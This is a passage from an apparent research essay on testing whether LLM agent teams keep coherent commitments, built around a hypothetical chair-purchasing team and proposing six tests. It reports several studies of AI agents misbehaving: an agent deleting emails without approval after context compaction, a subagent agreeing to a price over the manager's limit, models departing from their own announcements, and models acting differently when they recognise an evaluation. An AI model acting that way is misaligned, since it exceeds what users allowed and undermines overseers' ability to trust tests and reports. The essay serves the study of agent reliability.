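| State what the software can and can't do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
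| Tell the model to call the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The rewriting did best, but it never adds the missing tool call. The user gets an honest answer and still has no reminder.

The method examines only one turn, so it can show that a promise had no support when the agent made it, but not whether the agent later keeps a supported promise. It also checks only that the agent called a suitable tool, not that the details of the call match the promise. If the negotiating subagent promised to buy 50 chairs in six months but scheduled a task to buy five next week, the promise would pass.

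An agent also needs to back up its promises about what other agents will do. If a support chatbot writes "a colleague will call you back", Tang and colleagues require the chatbot to pass on the request, for example by opening a ticket. By the same test, the negotiating subagent shouldn't tell the supplier that the purchasing subagent will place an order unless it has sent that agent the task.

### Linking the promises in a chain of agents

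A team needs to track how one agent's promise depends on another's. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every delegation between agents create a commitment record. The record contains the requested result, the terms, the current state and each side's duties. The receiving agent has no duty to do the work until it accepts. It must then do the work and report important changes, while the delegating agent must monitor progress, check the result and find a replacement if something goes wrong.

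If the receiving agent delegates part of the work, it keeps its original duty, and the software links the new record to the old one. Suppose the orchestrator asks the purchasing subagent to get 50 chairs delivered, and the purchasing subagent asks a shipping agent to arrange transport. If the shipping agent fails, the purchasing subagent has to find another way to get the chairs delivered, because it still has that duty to the orchestrator.

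A record can be in one of nine states: requested, agreed, detached, executing, discharged, violated, cancelled, released or expired. The names mostly follow Singh's, but anyone who combines the two systems could misread "cancelled". In Singh's account the debtor cancels, while in this system the creditor, which is the delegating agent, does.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism, mainly with teams of 16 agents on mathematics, coding and office tasks. In the office tasks, they divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, the teams scored 72.8 on one set of these tasks, against 66.5 for the best rival method. When the researchers removed the states from the records, the score fell to 56.6. Agents using the full mechanism reported every tool failure they met and overcame about two-thirds of them.

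The tests measured whether teams finished their work and dealt with failures. They didn't include an agent that tried to release a commitment without the authority to do so. The protocol calls for checking the sender's authority before a record changes state, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a language model is likely to make mistakes if it does this check itself.

Two companies can also disagree about whether a promise still stands, because each keeps its own record and their messages can cross. *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a merchant, Alice, who has promised Bob a book if he pays $12. Alice cancels while Bob's payment is on its way. Bob's record then shows that Alice has to deliver the book, while Alice's shows no commitment.

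Their solution gives every commitment a transaction number. A cancellation or release permanently ends everything in that transaction, in whatever order the messages arrive, and doesn't affect other transactions. If Alice changes her mind, she has to start a new transaction. The two records will agree once all the messages have arrived, but that doesn't settle whether Bob gets his $12 back.

### Who owes what in the chair purchase

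Suppose the orchestrator has told the manager it will ask before anyone signs a service contract, and the purchasing subagent has told the orchestrator it will order the 200 chairs on Friday once it has the final price. There are then at least five commitments.

| Commitment | Debtor | Creditor | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $28,000 when 200 chairs arrive | The company | The supplier | The supplier, or someone it names |
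| Deliver the 200 chairs for $28,000 | The supplier | The company | The manager, or someone the company authorizes |
| Buy 50 more chairs in six months at $140 each | The company | The supplier | The supplier, or someone it names |
| Ask before anyone signs a service contract | The orchestrator | The manager | The manager |
| Order the 200 chairs on Friday, given the final price | The purchasing subagent | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, or the manager if the company's rules allow |

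The last two are entries in the team's records and create no legal obligations, but they still determine whose cancellation an agent should act on. The supplier can't excuse the orchestrator from asking the manager, even if it wants to sell the service contract. The budget subagent can't release anyone from any of the five unless somebody has given it that power.

The office manager's position differs from that of the manager in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The office manager instructs the team and can order it not to buy the extra 50 chairs. But the manager is on the debtor's side of that promise, so the order cancels the promise without releasing the company from it. The purchasing subagent should stop, and the ledger should show "cancelled by the company". If it showed "released", the company might not realise that the supplier could claim compensation.

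When the extra chairs fall due, a later agent will need a fuller record than a note that says "50 chairs, supplier, $140".

| The record should contain | For the extra 50 chairs |
|---|---|
| A transaction number | One that differs from the number for the first 200 chairs |
| The debtor and creditor | The company and the supplier |
| The terms and due date | 50 chairs at $140 each, six months after the agreement |
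| The original words | The message in which the company made the promise |
| Who can release it | The supplier's sales manager, for example |
| The status and its history | Open, with the sender and text of any message that changes it |
| What supports it | A scheduled task, and the agent that has accepted it |

The text of any release is especially important in a team. The purchasing subagent doesn't correspond with the supplier, so if the supplier writes "don't bother", the purchasing subagent will normally learn of it from the negotiating subagent or the orchestrator. Under Wei and colleagues' rules, it should check such a second-hand report with the creditor. Without a written policy, four of their six models checked in at most 10% of runs, and even GPT-6.1 Sol checked in only 44%. If the ledger contains the supplier's own message, the purchasing subagent can check who sent it and which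 chairs it refers to before dropping the order.

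## How could one test whether a system's commitment is coherent?

A ledger can show that a team recorded a promise, but not that the team's agents would all describe the promise the same way or act on it. An outsider can get evidence of whether a group acts as one agent by talking to it and seeing whether it stands by what it says, or by checking whether treating it as a single agent predicts what it does.

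### Talking to the group

We can learn about a person both by watching them and by dealing with them. But in *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Philip Pettit argues that in practice we can establish that a group is an agent only by dealing with it, directly or indirectly. He adds that the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments with others.

Watching a group tells us less than watching an individual, because some individual performs each of the group's acts. Suppose a customer complains about a late delivery, and the company apologises, names a new date and meets it. Even if three different employees handled those steps, the customer has dealt with a company that kept its word.

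Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists what a group needs to make commitments and honour them. The group must act flexibly as its goals require, and its members must intentionally go along with its guidance, even if not always voluntarily. That guidance comes from an authorized spokesperson or from a voice that the members construct, for example through a voting procedure.

No agent on the chair team speaks for the whole team. The negotiating subagent answered the supplier, and the orchestrator answered the manager. If the supplier now wrote, "You agreed to $32,000. When will you pay?" the reply would depend on which agent received the message.

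Language models also make this kind of evidence easier to fake. A committee has to organise itself to answer consistently for months, but a language model can write a consistent, courteous reply to almost any complaint without any information about what the other agents are doing. A tester therefore has to compare the reply with the other agents' messages and actions.

### Predicting the group as one agent

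In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take the second approach. They count a group as a collective agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

Their models have two layers. One contains events, such as an action and its result. The other contains the mechanisms that produce those events, and an agent's mechanism is its policy, the rule by which it chooses. A mechanism counts as an agent with a particular goal if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Under the main standard of rationality, called best response, policy s is rational in context c if and only if:

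s maximises E[U | s, c]

Here U measures how well the goal is met, E is the expected value, and c is the setting of all the other mechanisms. Anything would pass this test if it were assigned a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts.

To get from the members to the group, they build a simpler model in which one variable stands for the whole group. A translation τ turns what the members do into what the group does, and a translation ω turns a change made to the members into a change made to the group. The simpler model is valid if, for every change y that ω covers, both levels give the same probabilities:

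P(τ(members' actions) after y) = P(group's action after ω(y))

The group is a collective agent if its variable in a valid simpler model meets the definition of an agent.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make agents a collective agent. In one worked example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both want to maximize a shared score, which is 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. An agent that expects the other to choose 0 does best by choosing 0 too, so the pair can settle on either number. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1, so the single-agent model fails to predict that the pair can settle on 0. Two purchasing agents could similarly stay with the worse of two suppliers because each expected the other to. If each agent instead chose on the assumption that the other would respond well, only the better outcome would remain, and the pair would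 count as a collective agent.

A shared goal isn't necessary either. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" tries to predict rewards and an "actor" chooses whatever the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that together they act like a single agent that is pursuing it.

Another proof shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever the other mechanisms are. The proof assumes that changes at the members' level can produce every possible setting of the simpler model, and that the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on. Under those assumptions, the result would apply to a chair team whose agents followed fixed rules regardless of what the manager wanted.

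Groups can also come close to being one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated votes on pollution levels in five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with always guessing the original level, this model cut the error by 95% when the voting rule added up the citizens' preferences and by 89% when the median vote won. It did 9% worse than the guess when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. An agent team might resemble this last case if whichever agent answers first decides for everyone.

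Jørgensen and colleagues discuss teams of language models but don't test any. A tester would have to propose a goal for the team, change the offer or one agent's instructions, and run the team many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The single-agent model would then have to predict new runs better than a simple guess. For example, it predicts that a team with a $30,000 limit will turn down a $31,000 offer for chairs but accept it if the limit rises to $35,000. If the tester tells the budget subagent about the higher limit and the team's answer to the supplier never changes, the single-agent model leaves out something about how the team works.

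This method detects agency, not commitment. A school of fish may avoid a predator as if it were one agent, but it hasn't promised to do anything. To detect a commitment, the tester has to add or remove the promise and compare what the team does in each case.

### Six tests

There is no standard test of whether a team's commitment is coherent. The six tests proposed in this table combine both approaches with the legal and philosophical conditions for agreement.

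| Test | Measure | Condition it bears on | How to pass without being committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each agent separately what was promised, to whom and on what condition | Share of answers that match the message the creditor received | Gilbert's and Bratman's requirement of openness among the parties | All the agents read one file and none acts on it |
| Replace an agent or clear its memory, then ask again | Share of the terms that survive | Whether the promise belongs to something more lasting than a running copy | A database returns the terms, but no agent has the task |
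| Seek incompatible promises through two channels | Share of trials that produce two promises the team can't both keep | List and Pettit's requirement of consistency | The team never promises anything |
| Have the wrong person cancel | Promises dropped for the wrong person, and promises carried out after a valid release | The creditor's power to release | The team ignores all cancellations, which passes half the test |
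| Change the circumstances | Difference in conduct between runs with and without the promise | The legal duty to perform even when a bargain turns out badly | The team promises only what it would have done anyway |
| Compare with copies that never communicated | The team's score minus the copies' score | The difference between agreement and coincidence | One agent sends out an answer and the others repeat it |

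Researchers have run the cancellation test on single assistants, along with tests similar to the ones for memory, changed circumstances and unconnected copies. Nobody seems to have published a separate-questioning or two-channel test of promises made by agent teams.

### Do the agents give the same account?

The tester should put the questions to saved copies of the agents' conversations, because questioning the working team could remind it of the promise. The questions shouldn't contain the promise's terms. Some should ask about promises nobody made, to catch agents that say yes to everything.

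The agents don't all need to know everything. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) reviews research showing that human teams coordinate better when their members understand the work and one another in compatible ways, though they don't need identical knowledge. An agent that only compares fabrics could reasonably say it doesn't know the terms, but it would be a failure if the purchasing subagent didn't know the price or gave the wrong one.

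Copies of one model tend to answer alike, so a tester needs to compare matching answers with those of unconnected copies given the same background documents and questions. Unusual terms make a lucky match less likely, so a price of $137.40 per chair is a better test than $140.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test that uses existing records. Its agents guessed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. They couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The data was then shuffled to break the connections between agents and see whether the apparent coordination disappeared. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups of ten did better only when their members both behaved differently from one another and worked towards the same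 end. To test promises, one could pair the negotiating subagent from one run with the purchasing subagent from another. If the terms vary between runs and these mismatched pairs still agree as often as pairs from the same run, communication doesn't explain the agreement.

### Does the promise survive a loss of memory?

The experiments closest to the memory test concern users' instructions. When an agent's conversation grows too long, its software often replaces the older part with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent obeys at first, then deletes ten emails without approval after its software summarises the conversation. The study covers 750 test cases for each method of shortening conversations, plus 126 instructions from real software projects. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon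 LLM Agents* (2026), summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints on these tests, while extracting the constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in seven families of models, which followed rules before a summary and broke them afterwards.

A promise may be more or less likely to survive than these constraints, depending on where it is stored. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. An agent that can search its sent mail could likewise recover a promise to the supplier.

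Stored memories can also become misleading when software condenses them. In tests described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. For example, "The supplier has proposed a $4,000 service contract" could become "service contract, $4,000", which omits that the contract was only proposed. The tester should therefore check whether a new agent remembers agreements that were never made, as well as whether it has forgotten any that were.

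### Rival promises and invalid cancellations

For the two-channel test, one supplier could ask the negotiating subagent for a firm order of 200 chairs while another asks the orchestrator for the same. The company needs only 200. If both agents agree, the team has made promises that don't fit its purpose or budget.

Such a result counts against the team's coherence, but the company could still owe both suppliers. The agents may also have broken a commitment to one another. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) models a person who violates an earlier joint commitment by deciding, without telling the others, not to go to a party. An agent that privately accepts a second offer could likewise violate a joint commitment with its teammates.

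A team that never promises anything would pass the test, so the tester also has to report how often the team accepted a suitable offer when only one supplier asked.

The cancellation test already exists for single assistants. Wei and colleagues measured both errors and subtracted the promises that an assistant dropped when nobody had cancelled them, since it had forgotten those rather than obeyed a cancellation. In a team, the tester should send the cancellation to an agent other than the one that made the promise, because that agent may not have been told who can cancel it.

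*Worse Together* (2026) uses a related measure for teams whose agents serve different users. When one agent cancelled another user's job, a language model read the records to decide whether the job's owner had agreed beforehand or had only been told afterwards. The cancellation counted as a takeover only if neither had happened. Promises need a stricter rule, because telling the supplier afterwards that the order is off doesn't replace the supplier's consent.

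### Does the promise affect what the team does?

The tester should first check that the team had the tools to keep its promise, as Tang and colleagues do, and then change the circumstances to make the promise costly to keep. Suppose the team has promised to buy 50 chairs at $140 each, and another supplier then offers similar chairs for $90. A team that had made no promise should take the cheaper offer, but this team should buy from the first supplier or ask the manager whether to break the promise and pay compensation. If the team takes the cheaper offer in both cases without asking the manager, the promise had no effect.

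The tester should also change something that ought to affect what the system does. The company promised to pay for the first 200 chairs once they arrived, so a team that pays even if they never arrive isn't following the promise either.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce in six economic games. In one, players can put up to five tokens in a common pot, which is multiplied and shared, so each gains by leaving the contributions to others. A model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose privately. Nine models departed from their announcements in an average of 56.6% of scenarios.

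This is weaker evidence of broken promises than it sounds. The researchers assigned the announcements, set no penalty for departing from them, and tested one model at a time. They argue that models would probably depart from their own announcements too, but a model might give more weight to words it had written. Some of the departures also harmed nobody. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

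In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. A tester who only searched that reasoning for signs of bad faith would miss most of the broken promises, which matters for testing newer models too.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that had to build things together in the video game Minecraft. One agent might commit to delivering planks, and the other would owe the finished table once the software had verified that the planks had arrived. The software separately checked whether the agents had formed a commitment, whether they had fulfilled it, and whether the result was what the task required. A pair could do exactly what it had agreed to and still fail the task because it had given the work to the wrong agent. Likewise, the chair team could pay the full $32,000 it had promised and still break the manager's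 limit. *GenCoord* didn't measure whether agents revise a commitment when circumstances change later.

### How many promises in a row?

A single successful trial is weak evidence about a system that may act differently next time. If a team has a 90% chance of keeping a promise in each independent trial, its chance of keeping it in all eight of eight trials is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

This differs from a common way of scoring AI systems, which counts a success if any of several attempts works. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully rebooks a flight 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. The second figure is the relevant one for promises, because the supplier can't pick the best of three deliveries.

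Small numbers of trials can make a team look better than it is. If a team keeps 18 of 20 promises, raising 90% to the eighth power again gives a 43% chance of keeping eight in a row, but this method overestimates on average. An unbiased method takes every possible set of eight trials from the 20 and counts the share with no failures, which is 35%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same kind of counting to estimate the chance of at least one success.

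If a team keeps its promises in all 20 trials, its true rate of keeping them could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the team would keep all of eight promises only about 30% of the time. To have a 90% chance of keeping all eight, it would need to keep each one 98.7% of the time, and a tester would need about 230 trials without a failure to show that it does.

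These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which may not hold within one team. If a summary erases the whole list of promises in one run out of ten, and nothing else goes wrong, the team keeps all eight promises in 90% of runs and none in the rest. The tester should therefore record which promises fail together.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, but one that always fails scores 1. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) warns that a confidently wrong agent can agree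 with itself as reliably as a correct one. A test of commitment therefore has to report both consistency and the share of promises kept.

### The chair team's record

Suppose a tester examines two versions of the chair team. The first is the original, just after the negotiating subagent wrote "Agreed". The second has an "accept offer" tool, a ledger and a written policy on who can release a promise, and it has accepted the chairs alone for $28,000. Both the case and the results are hypothetical.

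| Test | Original team | Team with the tool, ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | The negotiating subagent reports a $32,000 deal, the orchestrator a $28,000 deal, and the other two no deal | All four give the right terms or point to the ledger |
| Cleared memory | A new negotiating subagent knows of no promise | A new subagent finds the promise and its terms in the ledger |
| Two channels | A second supplier also receives "Agreed" for 200 chairs | The tool blocks a second purchase because only $2,000 is left |
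| Wrong person cancels | No score, because the team orders nothing even when nobody cancels | It keeps the promise in 18 of 20 trials, and accepts the supplier's own release in all 20 |
| A cheaper offer arrives | It orders nothing, with or without the promise | It stays with the supplier in 17 of 20 trials; without the promise, it switches in all 20 |
| Unconnected copies | Copies with the manager's full request all decline the $32,000 offer, so they agree more than the team does | Copies without the ledger give the right terms in 2 of 20 trials, and the team does so in all 20 |

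The original team has no coherent commitment, but the company may still owe the supplier $32,000.

The second team does much better, partly because its software prevents the second purchase even if every agent wants to make it. The supplier has no reason to mind this, but the tester should also check whether an agent can still email "Agreed" to someone without using the tool. The team does worst on the test with the cheaper offer. If it keeps such promises 85% of the time, it will keep eight out of eight only about 27% of the time. An average over the six tests would hide this weakness, so the record should list each result separately.

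### Can conduct show a commitment?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the team is committed to anything. A team could pass any one of the tests without being committed, and running all six makes this harder but not impossible. On Searle's view, no record of behaviour could settle whether the agents have the intention that joint action requires. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since the same behaviour can generally fit more than one goal.

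But the law has never required direct evidence of a commitment in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000, written on the back of a restaurant bill. He later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take his words and conduct as serious. American sales law also lets courts interpret a contract by looking at how the parties have repeatedly carried it out.

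Traders rely on conduct in the same way, but they must be able to see it. In *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues ask when each party to a deal can check that the other has complied. They leave aside how an agent decides what to do and require that the creditor be able to observe the relevant events. If a shopkeeper sends goods by courier, the customer sees them arrive but the shopkeeper doesn't. A tracking service can inform the shopkeeper if the courier is answerable for the accuracy of its reports. An orchestrator's "order placed" message could likewise inform the supplier if the company takes responsibility for it.

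This answers the sceptic's doubt about whether the team made a promise and kept it. It doesn't show that anything in the team has an inner state of commitment, and it is less useful for predicting what the team will do next, because a developer can replace the team's model overnight. Testers should therefore record the exact models, instructions, tools and memory they examined, and repeat the tests when any of these change.

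### When the team recognises a test

A test is also a poor guide to later conduct if the agents can tell they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is evaluating it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A chair team might keep a promise to an obviously invented supplier to please the tester, or break it because no real supplier would lose anything.

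The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary prompts produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined. But a model that can tell the two apart may not act on the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction between models, and notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on what models did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

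In a team, one agent that recognises a test can tell the others. The tester should therefore search the messages between agents for such remarks, although finding none is only weak evidence that no agent recognised the test.

Tests that resemble ordinary work are harder to recognise. A real supplier could arrange with the company to ask for a second promise or send an invalid cancellation, using its usual address and a plausible order. The company can also count how many of the real promises in its ledger the team kept when they fell due. This avoids the problem of artificial tests but covers only situations that have come up, and few real promises may have involved a cheaper offer or an invalid cancellation. If the team keeps promises much more often in tests than in comparable real deals, the company should trust the record of real deals.
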